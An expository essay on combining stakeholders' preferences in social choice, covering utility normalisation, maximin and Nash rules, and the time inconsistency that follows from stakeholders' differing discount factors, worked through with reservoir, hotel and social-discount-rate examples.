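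Harsanyi's second argument concerns an observer who must choose a policy without knowing which stakeholder she will be. She has an equal chance of being each of them, with that person's preferences as well as their circumstances. If she obeys expected utility theory, she will maximise the average of everyone's utilities. This appears to give everyone equal weight, but as Mongin and Pivato explain, equal weights mean nothing until the scales of the utilities are fixed, since one can always double a person's utilities and halve their weight without changing the ranking of policies. The observer must therefore already know how being a farmer under one policy compares with being a fisher under another.

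Someone therefore has to compare different people's utilities. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, thought that everyone does this all the time. For example, a person with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert asks which friend would enjoy it most. He proposed that psychological laws, together with a person's genes, upbringing and experience, determine how much satisfaction they get from a situation. We know these laws badly and will make mistakes, especially about people whose background differs from ours, but a comparison can be mistaken and still be meaningful. He admitted that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much others enjoy abstract art that we don't enjoy ourselves.

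In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng looks for a natural unit instead. He borrows the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. Counting these increments would give each person a scale without asking them to choose a number, but people who notice finer differences would count for more.

### Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1

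A common way to avoid such judgments is to score each stakeholder's worst policy 0 and best policy 1, and add the results. Doubling a stakeholder's numbers then changes nothing. But the totals depend on which policies the council includes:

| Policies included | Store every year | Release when full, store when low |
|---|---|---|
| The three in the previous table | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| Without "release every year" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
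| All three, plus opening the dam for good (worth 0 to both) | 1.43 | 1.17 |

With three policies, "release when full, store when low" wins. Both groups prefer it to "release every year", yet dropping "release every year" produces a tie. Adding a policy that ruins the dam makes storing the winner. Nobody wants either of these extra policies, but the council's decision depends on whether it includes them.

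Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give the method a firmer basis. They assume expected utility for the group, a strong Pareto principle and anonymity, meaning that swapping people's preferences does not change the result. They then weaken one of two further conditions, and in either case the decision-maker must add people's utilities with equal weights. If removing an option from the menu may sometimes affect how the others rank, each person's utilities run from 0 to 1 over the available options. If preferences about unavailable options may sometimes matter, the utilities run from 0 to 1 over everything possible in that setting.

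They borrow an example from Pearce to show why unavailable options matter. Five children face a choice between x and y. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. Four of the five prefer x. If the children's utility scales cover only x and y, one extra toy counts for as much as a life, and x wins by 4 to 1. If the scales also cover outcomes in which one of the other four children dies, the extra toy counts for almost nothing and y wins.

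The example is a strong argument for the wider scale. It also shows that normalisation assumes the distance between worst and best is equally important for everyone. That is plausible when the worst possibility for each child is death, but much less so in the reservoir table, where the fishers might lose their living and the farmers part of a harvest. Someone must also decide which outcomes count as possible. Peitler and Schlag criticise an earlier proposal because a planner could justify nearly any decision by choosing the set of relevant outcomes to suit it. The dam example shows that their wider scale is open to similar abuse unless the council fixes the list of possible outcomes in advance.

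### Compromises that no weighted sum selects

The maximin rule maximises the lowest utility, and the Nash rule maximises the product of everyone's utilities, as in the earlier table for a single full year. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who did not know their place in society would adopt something like maximin. Moving a person's zero point can change the Nash result, so the council must first fix each person's zero, for example at the utility that person would get without an agreement, and exclude policies that put anyone below it.

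Suppose three policies have these utilities for two stakeholders:

| Policy | Utilities | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0, 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 4, 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

If the council has to pick one of the three, maximin and Nash both choose the third, but no weighted sum with positive weights does. With weights a and b, the first policy scores 10a, the second 10b and the third 4(a + b). The larger of a and b is at least half of a + b, so the better of the first two always scores at least 5(a + b).

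This follows from Harsanyi's premises. A coin toss between the first two policies gives each stakeholder an expected utility of 5, so both prefer it to the third policy, and by the Pareto principle the decision-maker must too. But a decision-maker who obeys expected utility theory can't rank a toss above both of its possible results, so at least one of the first two policies must be better than the third. A sum can still favor some compromises. With equal weights, the third policy would win if it gave each stakeholder 6.

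In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on machines that serve several stakeholders, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) warn that a weighted sum may not produce the behaviour its designers intended. One alternative they describe is the generalised Gini function, which sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight. In the example, the third policy ranks first once the lower utility has more than 60% of the weight. At 100%, the function is the same as maximin.

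These results change if the council may use lotteries and applies its formula to expected utilities. The coin toss then has a minimum of 5 and a product of 25, so maximin and Nash both rank it above the third policy. They also rank it above giving everything to one person, as Diamond does. If the council instead applies the formula after the coin has landed, one stakeholder always has 0 and the third policy still ranks first. But the council has then rejected a toss that both stakeholders wanted.

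A council that does choose the toss must also carry out the result. Suppose it uses the Nash rule and the first stakeholder wins. The first policy now has a product of 0 and the third a product of 16, so a council that recalculates will abandon the result and give each stakeholder 4, less than the 5 each expected before the toss. Epstein and Segal's correction prevents this by changing the formula after the toss to u₁u₂ + 10u₁, which gives the first policy a score of 100 and the third 56.

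## When stakeholders differ in patience

A council that uses the Nash rule may abandon its plan after a coin has landed, and one that adds up utilities may do so just because a year has passed if its stakeholders have different discount factors. Differences in patience are common. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which 86.5% of the variation in patience was between people in the same country.

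Suppose two farmers get the same rewards from the reservoir, but one has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5. A council that gives them equal weight multiplies a reward t years away by the average of 0.9ᵗ and 0.5ᵗ:

| Years ahead | Patient farmer | Impatient farmer | Average | Average divided by the previous year's | Patient farmer's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 50% |
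| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 85% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 91% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 95% |

Although each farmer's discount factor is constant over time, no single factor describes the two of them together. The group's factor is 0.70 for the first step and 0.76 for the second, and it rises towards 0.9 because the impatient farmer soon gives almost no weight to the years being compared.

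The council will therefore change its mind. Offered 10 today or 14 next year, it takes the 10, because 14 × 0.70 is only 9.8. Offered 10 next year or 14 the year after, it prefers to wait, because the 14 is now worth 7.4 to it and the 10 is worth 7.0. But when next year comes, the council faces the first choice again and takes the 10. It reverses its decision even though the impatient farmer always wanted the 10 and the patient farmer always wanted the 14.

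Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that these reversals always occur when a decision-maker maximises a weighted sum for people who share a yearly utility function but not a discount factor. The reversals always show present bias, meaning that the group is less patient about the near future than about the distant future. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group multiplies a reward t years away by 1/(1 + t), which is the "hyperbolic" curve that researchers often use to describe impulsive individuals. A parliament can therefore look impulsive even when none of its members is, and this effect is separate from any short-sightedness caused by turnover in office.

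### Two plans that do not survive replanning

Pitis gives an example of one person with two motives, who could equally be two stakeholders. Every day the person either works or plays. Play earns 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The person adds the two discounted totals:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
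| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

From today's perspective, playing today is worth 0.50 and working today is worth 0.30. Playing tomorrow is worth 0.25 and working tomorrow 0.27, and working is also worth more on every later day. The best plan is therefore to play today and work from then on. But when tomorrow comes, playing that day will be worth 0.50 and working 0.30, so someone who replans every morning will play every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

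In this case, today's action has no effect on tomorrow's options. It does in the example with which Bahmani and colleagues show the need for memory. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can renovate it once, which costs each of them $1 million in that year and raises their earnings to $6 million each in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. These are their discounted totals, in millions of dollars:

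| Years of waiting before they invest | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to invest in a renovation at once, and Bob never wants to. Compared with never investing, renovating after k years gives Alice a gain of 2 × (2/3)ᵏ and Bob a loss of 2.5 × (1/3)ᵏ. Bob's loss shrinks faster than Alice's gain, so a short delay helps him more than it hurts her. The best joint plan is to invest after two years.

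A manager who makes a new plan after one year faces the same table, since the hotel hasn't changed. The best plan is again to wait two years. The manager therefore never invests, and the total is 13.50 instead of 14.11.

A policy without memory has to treat every year before the renovation alike, so without randomising it can only invest at once or never. Tossing a coin helps a little. Investing with a probability of one in four each year gives an expected total of 13.67. (Bahmani and colleagues attach the one in four to waiting, but the figure is right only if it is the chance of investing.)

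### What the theorems assume

One might hope to avoid these reversals by combining preferences in some way other than a weighted sum. To see what is possible, it helps to separate three properties that a person with a constant discount factor has all at once. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, define them roughly as follows:

- **Stationarity** concerns judgments made at a single date. If a decision-maker prefers one stream of benefits to another, it still prefers it, today, when both start a year later and the same benefit fills the gap.
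- **Time invariance** means that the decision-maker ranks the streams ahead of it in the same way every year, whatever the date and whatever has happened before.
- **Time consistency**, as before, means that today's best plan is still judged best later.

Any two of these properties imply the third, but a decision-maker can have one without the others. Suppose a council counts the coming year in full and applies an extra penalty to everything after it. If it uses this formula every year, it has time invariance but neither of the other two properties. If it applies the penalty only in its founding year and discounts normally afterwards, it is time-consistent, but the way it weighs the coming year against later ones changes after the first year.

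Jackson and Yariv's main theorem concerns benefits that everybody shares, such as a public reservoir. It has four premises:

1. Each stakeholder adds up yearly utilities, discounted by their own constant factor. Each yearly utility rises smoothly with the benefit.
2. The decision-maker also scores every stream with a utility function, and the score varies smoothly.
3. The decision-maker obeys the Pareto principle.
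4. The decision-maker's ranking of two streams stays the same if both start a year later with the same benefit put in front. It also does not depend on the size of the benefits in years when the two streams are identical.

Jackson and Yariv prove that the decision-maker must then use the discount factor of one of the stakeholders. If all the discount factors differ, it must adopt that stakeholder's preferences and ignore everyone else's.

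The proof starts from a result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who showed in 1960 that the fourth premise forces the decision-maker to use a single constant discount factor. The remaining task is to show that any factor other than a stakeholder's own leads to a breach of the Pareto principle. Take the two farmers again, and suppose the council splits the difference and uses 0.7. Somebody proposes to raise this year's benefit by 47, cut next year's by 140 and raise the following year's by 100. If yearly utility is simply the size of the benefit, the change is worth:

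- 47 − 0.9 × 140 + 0.81 × 100 = +2 to the patient farmer
- 47 − 0.5 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = +2 to the impatient farmer
- 47 − 0.7 × 140 + 0.49 × 100 = −2 to the council

Both farmers want the change, but the council rejects it. The impatient farmer likes the extra 47 now, and the patient one likes the extra 100 later. Compared with the farmers, a council whose discount factor lies between theirs cares most about the middle year, when the change leaves the farmers worse off. Jackson and Yariv show how to build a proposal like this for any set of different discount factors. The construction needs three periods, and with only two, a council could safely use the average factor.

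The conclusion resembles Arrow's, but Pakhnin points out that "dictator" has a weaker meaning in Jackson and Yariv's theorem. Arrow's dictator prevails whatever preferences people have, while theirs is whoever happens to match the collective preferences in one particular society. A council that always adopts the median discount factor would therefore count as dictatorial, even though it could follow a different person if the population changed. This rule works for a council that mainly wants to be predictable, but it ignores how much everyone else gains or loses.

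Pakhnin also reports a 2011 theorem by Stéphane Zuber for the case where each person has a separate stream of benefits. Individuals may have any preferences over their own streams. The planner adds up their utilities with equal weights, respects the Pareto principle and uses the same ranking at every date. Zuber proves that the planner can also be stationary and time-consistent only if every individual has the same constant discount factor. The planner can't avoid this condition by adopting one person's preferences, because everyone's utility counts.

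Relaxing the fourth premise doesn't remove the reversals. Jackson and Yariv let the planner give each future year any weight, as long as the planner still adds up discounted yearly utilities. If all stakeholders share one yearly utility function with an unlimited range, the planner must still use a weighted sum of their totals to satisfy the Pareto principle. The planner therefore either uses one discount factor or is present-biased.

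### Voting on streams of benefits

Majority voting doesn't require a collective utility function at all. If the stakeholders differ only in their discount factors, one might also expect the median voter to settle every vote. Add a third farmer with a factor of 0.7 and put two proposals to the vote:

| Proposal | Change this year, next year, year after | Farmer with 0.5 | Farmer with 0.7 | Farmer with 0.9 |
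|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large swap | +47, −140, +100 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Small swap | +34, −85, +50 | +4 | −1 | −2 |

The most and least patient farmers vote for the large swap over no change. The two less patient farmers vote for the small swap over the large one, and the two more patient farmers vote for no change over the small swap. The council's majority votes again form a Condorcet cycle, although the farmers disagree only about how much to discount.

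This is a variant of an example by Jackson and Yariv. They prove that majority preferences contain a cycle if voters can propose any stream and no group with identical discount factors forms a majority. The result assumes at least three voters, all with the same continuous, increasing yearly utility function. They extend it to many rules that require larger majorities or give some people more votes.

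The median voter loses because a stream has as many dimensions as it has years. An impatient voter and a patient one can always agree to take from the middle years and add to the early and late ones. Pakhnin describes a procedure, proposed by Nathaniel Beck in 1978, that prevents this by restricting the ballot. Each voter nominates their favorite stream, and the council votes only on the nominations. Suppose the three farmers must divide a fixed amount of water over three years, and yearly utility is the logarithm of the amount. The impatient farmer nominates a split of 57%, 29% and 14%, the median farmer 46%, 32% and 22%, and the patient farmer 37%, 33% and 30%. The median farmer's nomination beats each of the others by two votes to one.

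Beck's procedure gives a stable result, and the council would keep to it if it used the median farmer's discount factor every year. But a majority would prefer some stream that nobody nominated, so the rules have to keep that stream off the ballot, as they did when the council voted on one dimension at a time.

### People acting as planners

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose on behalf of others who differ in patience. In a laboratory at UCLA, 60 subjects each made 38 choices between two streams of benefits for a group of three. A subject's choices determined what other people in the room earned, but not what the subject earned.

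The experimenters assigned each group member a discount factor rather than making anyone wait for a payment, because people can borrow and save, which would have made their actual patience hard to measure. For a member with a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit of 100 paid 100 in the first period and 90 in the second. Most subjects saw only the resulting payoffs. In control sessions, subjects saw the benefit streams and discount factors, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from those of the other subjects.

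One pair of choices involved members with factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and a third member who received 80 in every case:

| Option | Member with 0.2 | Member with 0.9 | Third member | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 in the first period | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 in the second period | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 in the second period | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 in the third period | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

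Subjects chose between the first two options and, separately, between the last two. More than a third took the earlier benefit in the first choice and the later one in the second. Across all choices of this type, 75% of the 60 subjects were present-biased and only one was what Jackson and Yariv call time-consistent. The rest had the opposite bias or showed no clear pattern. Just under a third of subjects behaved as if they cared only about the sum of the payoffs, and the others also gave some weight to equality.

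Millner and Heal object that the experiment tested stationarity, not time consistency, because all the choices were one-off. To test consistency, the experimenters would have had to let subjects choose a stream, pay out its first period, and then ask whether they still wanted the rest. In such a test, subjects might well have kept to their plans.

The objection is right, and it limits what we can conclude from the 2% figure. A subject who just adds the numbers in the table picks the first option and then the last, so present bias can arise here without weakness of will. The experiment provides good evidence that people try to balance the interests of patient and impatient members when they choose for a group, but little evidence about whether they would later go back on a decision.

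### Keeping the weights from the first year

Millner and Heal's criticism applies to the theorem too. Jackson and Yariv's ranking of streams does not depend on the date, so the decision-maker uses the same ranking every year. In Millner and Heal's terms, the fourth premise combines stationarity with time invariance. If stakeholders differ in patience, a decision-maker that takes more than one of them into account cannot be stationary, but it can still be time-consistent if it gives up time invariance.

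All it has to do is keep maximising the sum it started with. Seen from a later year, this means multiplying each stakeholder's weight by their discount factor once for every year that has passed. If stakeholder i starts with weight wᵢ and has discount factor βᵢ, then after τ years the share is

wᵢβᵢ^τ / (w₁β₁^τ + … + wₙβₙ^τ)

Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum of such stakeholders' utilities is time-consistent if and only if the weights change in this way. The sum is time-invariant if and only if the weights stay fixed, so it can be both only if every stakeholder with nonzero weight has the same discount factor.

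In the hotel, Alice and Bob start with equal weights. After one year Alice has two thirds of the weight, and after two years she has 80%. The manager then finds it best to invest, as planned.

The drawback is that the more patient stakeholders' preferences come to dominate. With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the patient farmer's share of the weight follows the last column of the first table and reaches 95% after five years. Equal weights also favoured the patient farmer from the start. A benefit of 1 every year has a total value of 10 to the patient farmer and 2 to the impatient one, so the patient farmer's preferences carry most of the weight over the whole future. The council could scale each farmer's total to 1, which would give the impatient farmer five sixths of the initial weight. The patient farmer's share would still reach 95%, but after eight years instead of five.

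When people have separate consumption streams, the impatient eventually get almost nothing. If their yearly utility is logarithmic, each person's share of total consumption equals their share of the total weight. Pakhnin notes that even a tiny difference in patience leaves the less patient with almost nothing in the long run, and doubts that such a plan is optimal in any appealing sense.

### Is the takeover fair?

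Millner and Heal defend changing weights with a story about twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner divides it equally. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved most of hers. A time-invariant planner ignores the past, treats their claims as equal, and gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Millner and Heal think most people would find this unfair.

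The changing weights look less strange if the planner cares about how the twins' lives go from the inheritance onwards. In that case Ada's weight has not fallen, because the planner still counts both twins' totals equally, and hers includes what she has already enjoyed. As Millner and Heal show, the planner can't learn from the twins' choices whether to include past enjoyment, since nobody can choose their past.

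That defence works only for people who are there from the beginning. An impatient farmer who moves to the reservoir in year five has had none of the early releases that compensated the first impatient farmer, but the council would still give the two of them together only 5% of the weight. How much the newcomer's preferences count depends on a plan that other people agreed before he came.

Pitis also worries that if preferences change between generations, a perfectly time-consistent society is stuck with the preferences of its first decision-makers. Letting every future generation contribute to the original sum does not help much. If benefits are bounded and every generation has a positive weight, the weights must shrink towards zero, so some finite number of early generations effectively decides for the rest.

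It doesn't follow that each generation should start afresh with equal weights. Suppose the hotel passed to new owners every year, with the same mixture of patience. Each set of owners would have a full say, but they would put off the renovation, so all of them after the first few would have a worse hotel and earn 3 a year instead of 6. Millner and Heal therefore offer time invariance as a realistic description of how successive generations behave, and don't claim that it is right.

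For choices across generations, they describe a different sum, which adds up the weighted lifetime utility of everyone who will ever live and ignores people's opinions about how much their descendants should matter. This sum is time-consistent and treats people born later better than either fixed or changing weights do. But it requires people alive today to set aside their own views, and a council they elect may not accept that.

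In a 2018 paper that Pakhnin summarises, Feng and Ke argue that the usual Pareto principle is too strong because it lets people alive today overrule everyone else whenever they agree. In their version, the planner has to follow a preference only if every person in every generation shares it. Both of today's farmers gain 2 from the large swap, but their successors next year lose 140 at once and gain 100 a year later, which leaves them worse off whether their discount factor is 0.5 or 0.9. The council may therefore reject the swap, and 0.7 becomes an acceptable discount factor.

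If everyone has the same yearly utility function, any constant discount factor above the least patient stakeholder's satisfies the weaker principle without ignoring anyone, so the planner can have all three properties. Feng and Ke's change seems the most natural one when some of the people affected are not yet born, because they are the ones who would object to the swap. It still leaves a wide range of factors, which matters when a government has to pick one rate for its public projects.

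### Planning against one's own changes of mind

Decision-makers who can neither fix the weights for good nor ignore the problem can still look for a plan that they will not want to change when they reconsider it. Cao, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates*, look for such a plan for a firm that must decide when to pay out its surplus to shareholders with different discount rates. In the simplest kind of plan, the firm pays whenever the surplus is above a certain level. A plan is an equilibrium if the planner never gains by briefly departing from it and then returning to it.

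With a weighted sum of the shareholders' values, exactly one plan of this kind is an equilibrium. The more shareholders are patient, the higher the surplus it requires before paying out. With some other formulas, including one that adds up logarithms of the shareholders' values, no plan of this kind is an equilibrium. Millner and Heal argue that inconsistency is avoidable, although Cao and colleagues cite them among the works showing that it is not. A planner who resets the weights each time still faces the problem that Cao and colleagues set out to solve.

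In the hotel example, even a manager who foresees every future change of mind never invests. With fresh equal weights, investing now gives a total of 13.00, while waiting gives at least 13.50, whatever the manager expects to happen later. Alice and Bob would need a contract that commits them to the renovation in year two.

### Memory as part of the state

Pitis carries the analysis over to Markov decision processes. He proves that no procedure for combining stakeholders' preferences meets all of these conditions:

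- Each stakeholder and the decision-maker obey expected utility theory when they compare policies and starting states.
- They are all time-consistent.
- The indifference half of the Pareto principle holds.
- The procedure works for any combination of preferences, and each stakeholder can make a difference to the result.

(There must also be at least three policies, none of which is a random mixture of the other two.)

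The proof considers two policies between which one stakeholder is indifferent and another is not. When the decision-maker compares them, its preference can come only from the second stakeholder. If both policies start one step later, the strength of that preference must shrink by the second stakeholder's discount factor, so the decision-maker must have the same factor. Exchanging the stakeholders' roles shows that it must also have the first stakeholder's factor, which is impossible when the two factors differ. The decision-maker also cannot follow one stakeholder and ignore the rest, as it could in Jackson and Yariv's theorem, because every stakeholder's preferences must affect the decision-maker's.

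Pitis traces the conflict to the assumption that the decision-maker's view of the future depends only on the present state. If that view can also depend on the past, all the conditions can hold together. The decision-maker keeps one extra number for each stakeholder and multiplies it at every step by that stakeholder's discount factor. These numbers give the same changing weights as Millner and Heal's formula. In the work-and-play case, the weights after the first day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing is worth 0.25 and working 0.27, so the person starts work as planned.

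This takes very little memory. In the reservoir, twenty years of water levels and actions could unfold in up to 4²⁰ (about a trillion) ways, but a council with two stakeholders needs to remember only two numbers. Once the council adds them to the state, it can plan with standard methods.

The extra memory makes the original plan workable, but the more patient stakeholders still come to dominate. Pitis therefore suggests historical discounting, which mixes some of the current generation's initial weights back in at each step. In his test, the person gradually comes to value an occasional day of play. If 90% of the weight carries over each day and 10% comes from the initial weights, the person plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. The first day's planner gets a value of 3.11, compared with 3.20 from keeping to the original plan and 2.64 from starting afresh every day.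 Later preferences still prevail eventually. The compromise is attractive, though Pitis offers no principle for choosing the 90%.

### Counting the years

If each stakeholder has one constant discount factor, the extra numbers depend only on how many years have passed, so a council could track the year instead. Bahmani and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy based only on the state and the number of steps taken so far can achieve the highest possible sum. After a certain step, the policy can depend on the state alone.

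They find this policy in two stages. First, they work out what the council should do in the long run. Because the most patient stakeholder eventually outweighs the others, this is the best policy for that person alone, with the next most patient stakeholder breaking any ties. Then they calculate how long it can still be worth departing from that policy for the sake of less patient people, and work backwards through that period from the last year to the first. In the hotel example, the long-run policy is to invest, and the only worthwhile departure is the two-year wait.

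The calculation is fast unless two discount factors are almost equal. In Bahmani and colleagues' example, factors of about 0.526 and 0.524 require the council to look 762 steps ahead, and a pair near 0.5025 that differs only in the fifth decimal place requires about 120,000 steps. In practice, people round discount factors, so such cases should be rare. In tests with two stakeholders and up to 2,000 states, the running time grew in proportion to the number of states.

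A council might still prefer a policy without memory because it is easier to explain and check, but Bahmani and colleagues prove that finding a good one is harder. Deciding whether any memoryless policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, even with only two stakeholders who receive identical rewards. A method that stayed fast on large problems would therefore also quickly solve many other problems for which no fast method is known.

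The proof translates logic puzzles into planning problems whose stakeholders have discount factors of 0.54 and 0.4. Some states in these problems offer an investment that gives each stakeholder a reward of −1 at first and then 1 in every later period. The investment is worthwhile if the decision-maker arrives late, when the patient stakeholder has most of the weight, but not if it arrives early. A memoryless policy must make the same choice in both cases. Deciding which arrivals to favour in every such state is as hard as solving the original puzzle, whereas a policy that counts steps can choose differently at each arrival.

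## A case: choosing a discount rate for public projects

Differences in patience become a practical problem when a government must pick one discount rate for its public projects. This social discount rate does the same work as a stakeholder's discount factor, but it applies to money and comes as a percentage. At a rate of 7%, the government divides a benefit by 1.07 for each year of delay. Over a century, small differences in the rate become very large:

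| Discount rate | Value today of 1,000,000 in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 370,000 |
| 2% | 138,000 |
| 3% | 52,000 |
| 7% | 1,150 |

Suppose the council could spend 100,000 today on lining the reservoir, which would save water worth 1,000,000 in 100 years and have no other effect. It should go ahead at a discount rate of 1% or 2%, but not at 3% or 7%.

Economists who advise on climate change have disagreed almost as widely. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) contrasts Nicholas Stern's central rate of 1.4% with William Nordhaus's long-term rate of 4.5%. The council's million is worth about 249,000 today at Stern's rate and about 12,000 at Nordhaus's.

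### What goes into the rate

Economists often break the rate into parts with a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928:

discount rate = δ + η × g

The first part, δ, is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which a benefit is discounted only because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g. The last number, η, measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. So when people get richer by g a year, the value of an extra pound to them falls by about η × g a year.

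A government that cares equally about every generation can still discount future benefits. If δ is 0, η is 1 and growth is 2%, the discount rate is 2%. After a century of such growth, people are about seven times richer, and the council values a benefit of one million to them at 138,000 today because they need it less.

Future growth is a factual question, though nobody knows the answer yet. Pure time preference is an ethical question, and Ramsey thought every generation's well-being should count equally, which makes δ zero. The remaining number, η, is partly factual and partly ethical. Economists can estimate it from how people spread their spending over their lives, but those estimates don't settle how much a society should mind inequality between generations.

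Some economists prefer to use the return on safe investments. If government bonds earn 3% after inflation, the council could put 52,000 into bonds and leave its successors a million, so spending 100,000 on the lining would be wasteful. This argument is strong if the money will stay invested for a century, but if the council would otherwise spend it on a festival, the bond return is little guide to what it owes its successors. The council therefore still has to choose whether to base its decision on that return.

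### Asking the experts

To find out where economists disagree, Drupp and colleagues wrote in 2014 to 627 people who had written about social discounting in leading economics journals since 2000. They received 262 replies, including 185 sets of figures for their main analysis.

The respondents had to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects that would affect later generations. They gave long-term global figures for each part of Ramsey's formula and for the interest rate on safe investments. They then recommended a discount rate and named the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. In this scenario, the organisation had already adjusted the benefits for risk.

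| Question | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of consumption per person | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2% to 5% |
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% to 8% |
| Loss of value as people get richer (η) | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Safe interest rate | 2% | 2.4% | 0% to 6% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 0% to 10% |

The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, and 38% of the experts gave 0.1% or less. But the median was higher, and Drupp and colleagues could not confirm the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's claim that experts broadly agree on zero or nearly zero. Four fifths of the experts thought that both ethics and market returns should influence the discount rate. Among the rest, those who relied only on market returns tended to recommend a rate about two percentage points higher than those who relied only on ethics.

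Only 36 experts recommended the rate that the Ramsey rule gives for their own answers. Some recommended a lower rate because growth is uncertain, and a government should save more if the future may be poor. Others expected nature to become scarcer and more valuable, and experts who raised this point recommended rates about one percentage point lower than the rest. Those who recommended a higher rate than the formula gives often argued that public money could earn more elsewhere.

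The formula also has a problem that resembles voting on one issue at a time: the rate depends on whether one takes the median before or after applying the formula. Putting the experts' median answers into it gives 0.5 + 1 × 1.6 = 2.1%. Applying it to each expert's answers and taking the median of the results gives 3%. The council would line the reservoir at 2.1% but not at 3%.

### Acceptable to most, best for fewer

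The experts agreed much more about which rates they were comfortable with than about which rate to recommend. A rate of 2% was acceptable to 77% of them, more than any other rate. Stern's 1.4% was acceptable to 58% and Nordhaus's 4.5% to 31%.

This is possible because an expert can accept a rate without thinking it best. Suppose one expert favours 1% and would accept anything from 0% to 2%, a second favours 2.5% and would accept 1.5% to 4%, and a third favours 4% and would accept 2% to 5%. All three would accept 2%, although none of them favours it. Their ranges may reflect doubt about growth, respect for colleagues who disagree, or a wish to give advice that a government will use.

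This kind of agreement may be enough for a council that needs a decision, but the remaining disagreement is not small. The expert who favours 1% values the council's million at 370,000, and would have to accept a value of 138,000 at 2%. "Comfortable" may also mean different things to different people, as "good" and "acceptable" did when stakeholders graded policies. Someone who names a narrow range makes compromise look harder than a more easygoing person with the same opinion does.

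The survey also included only economists with relevant publications. Of those whose sex Drupp and colleagues recorded, 167 were men and 16 were women. The experts based in Europe recommended 1.9% on average and the others 2.6%. Drupp and colleagues defend asking specialists on the grounds that the questions are hard. That seems a good reason to ask them for growth forecasts, but a weaker one for letting them choose δ, since knowing economics doesn't give anyone a special claim to decide how much later generations should count.

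### Averaging rates or discount factors

Taking the median is the simplest way to get one number from the answers. If the experts' preferences are single-peaked, the median also beats any other rate in a majority vote. But it doesn't depend on how far away the other answers are, so an expert who answers 10% has no more influence on it than one who answers 3%.

Martin Weitzman proposed a method that does take account of distance. In 2001 he reported a survey of over 2,000 economists, whose answers ran from −3% to 27%. Instead of averaging their rates, he worked out the discount factor that each rate implies for a given year and averaged those. Suppose half the experts say 1% and half say 7%:

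| Years ahead | Factor at 1% | Factor at 7% | Average factor | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.935 | 0.962 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 0.742 | 0.131 | 0.437 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 1.2% |

The ordinary average of the two rates is 4%, and at that rate the council's million is worth about 20,000. Weitzman's method makes it worth 185,000, so the council lines the reservoir. The equivalent rate falls with time because the more patient view comes to dominate, as it did with the two farmers.

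### Uncertainty about facts and conflict over values

One objection to Weitzman's method is that it treats a conflict of values as if it were uncertainty about a fact. If the experts are forecasting the return on capital, one rate will turn out to be right, and averaging the discount factors gives the benefit's expected value today, provided each answer is equally likely to be right. If they disagree about how much future people matter, no later observation will show which rate is right, so 1.7% is not an estimate of a true rate.

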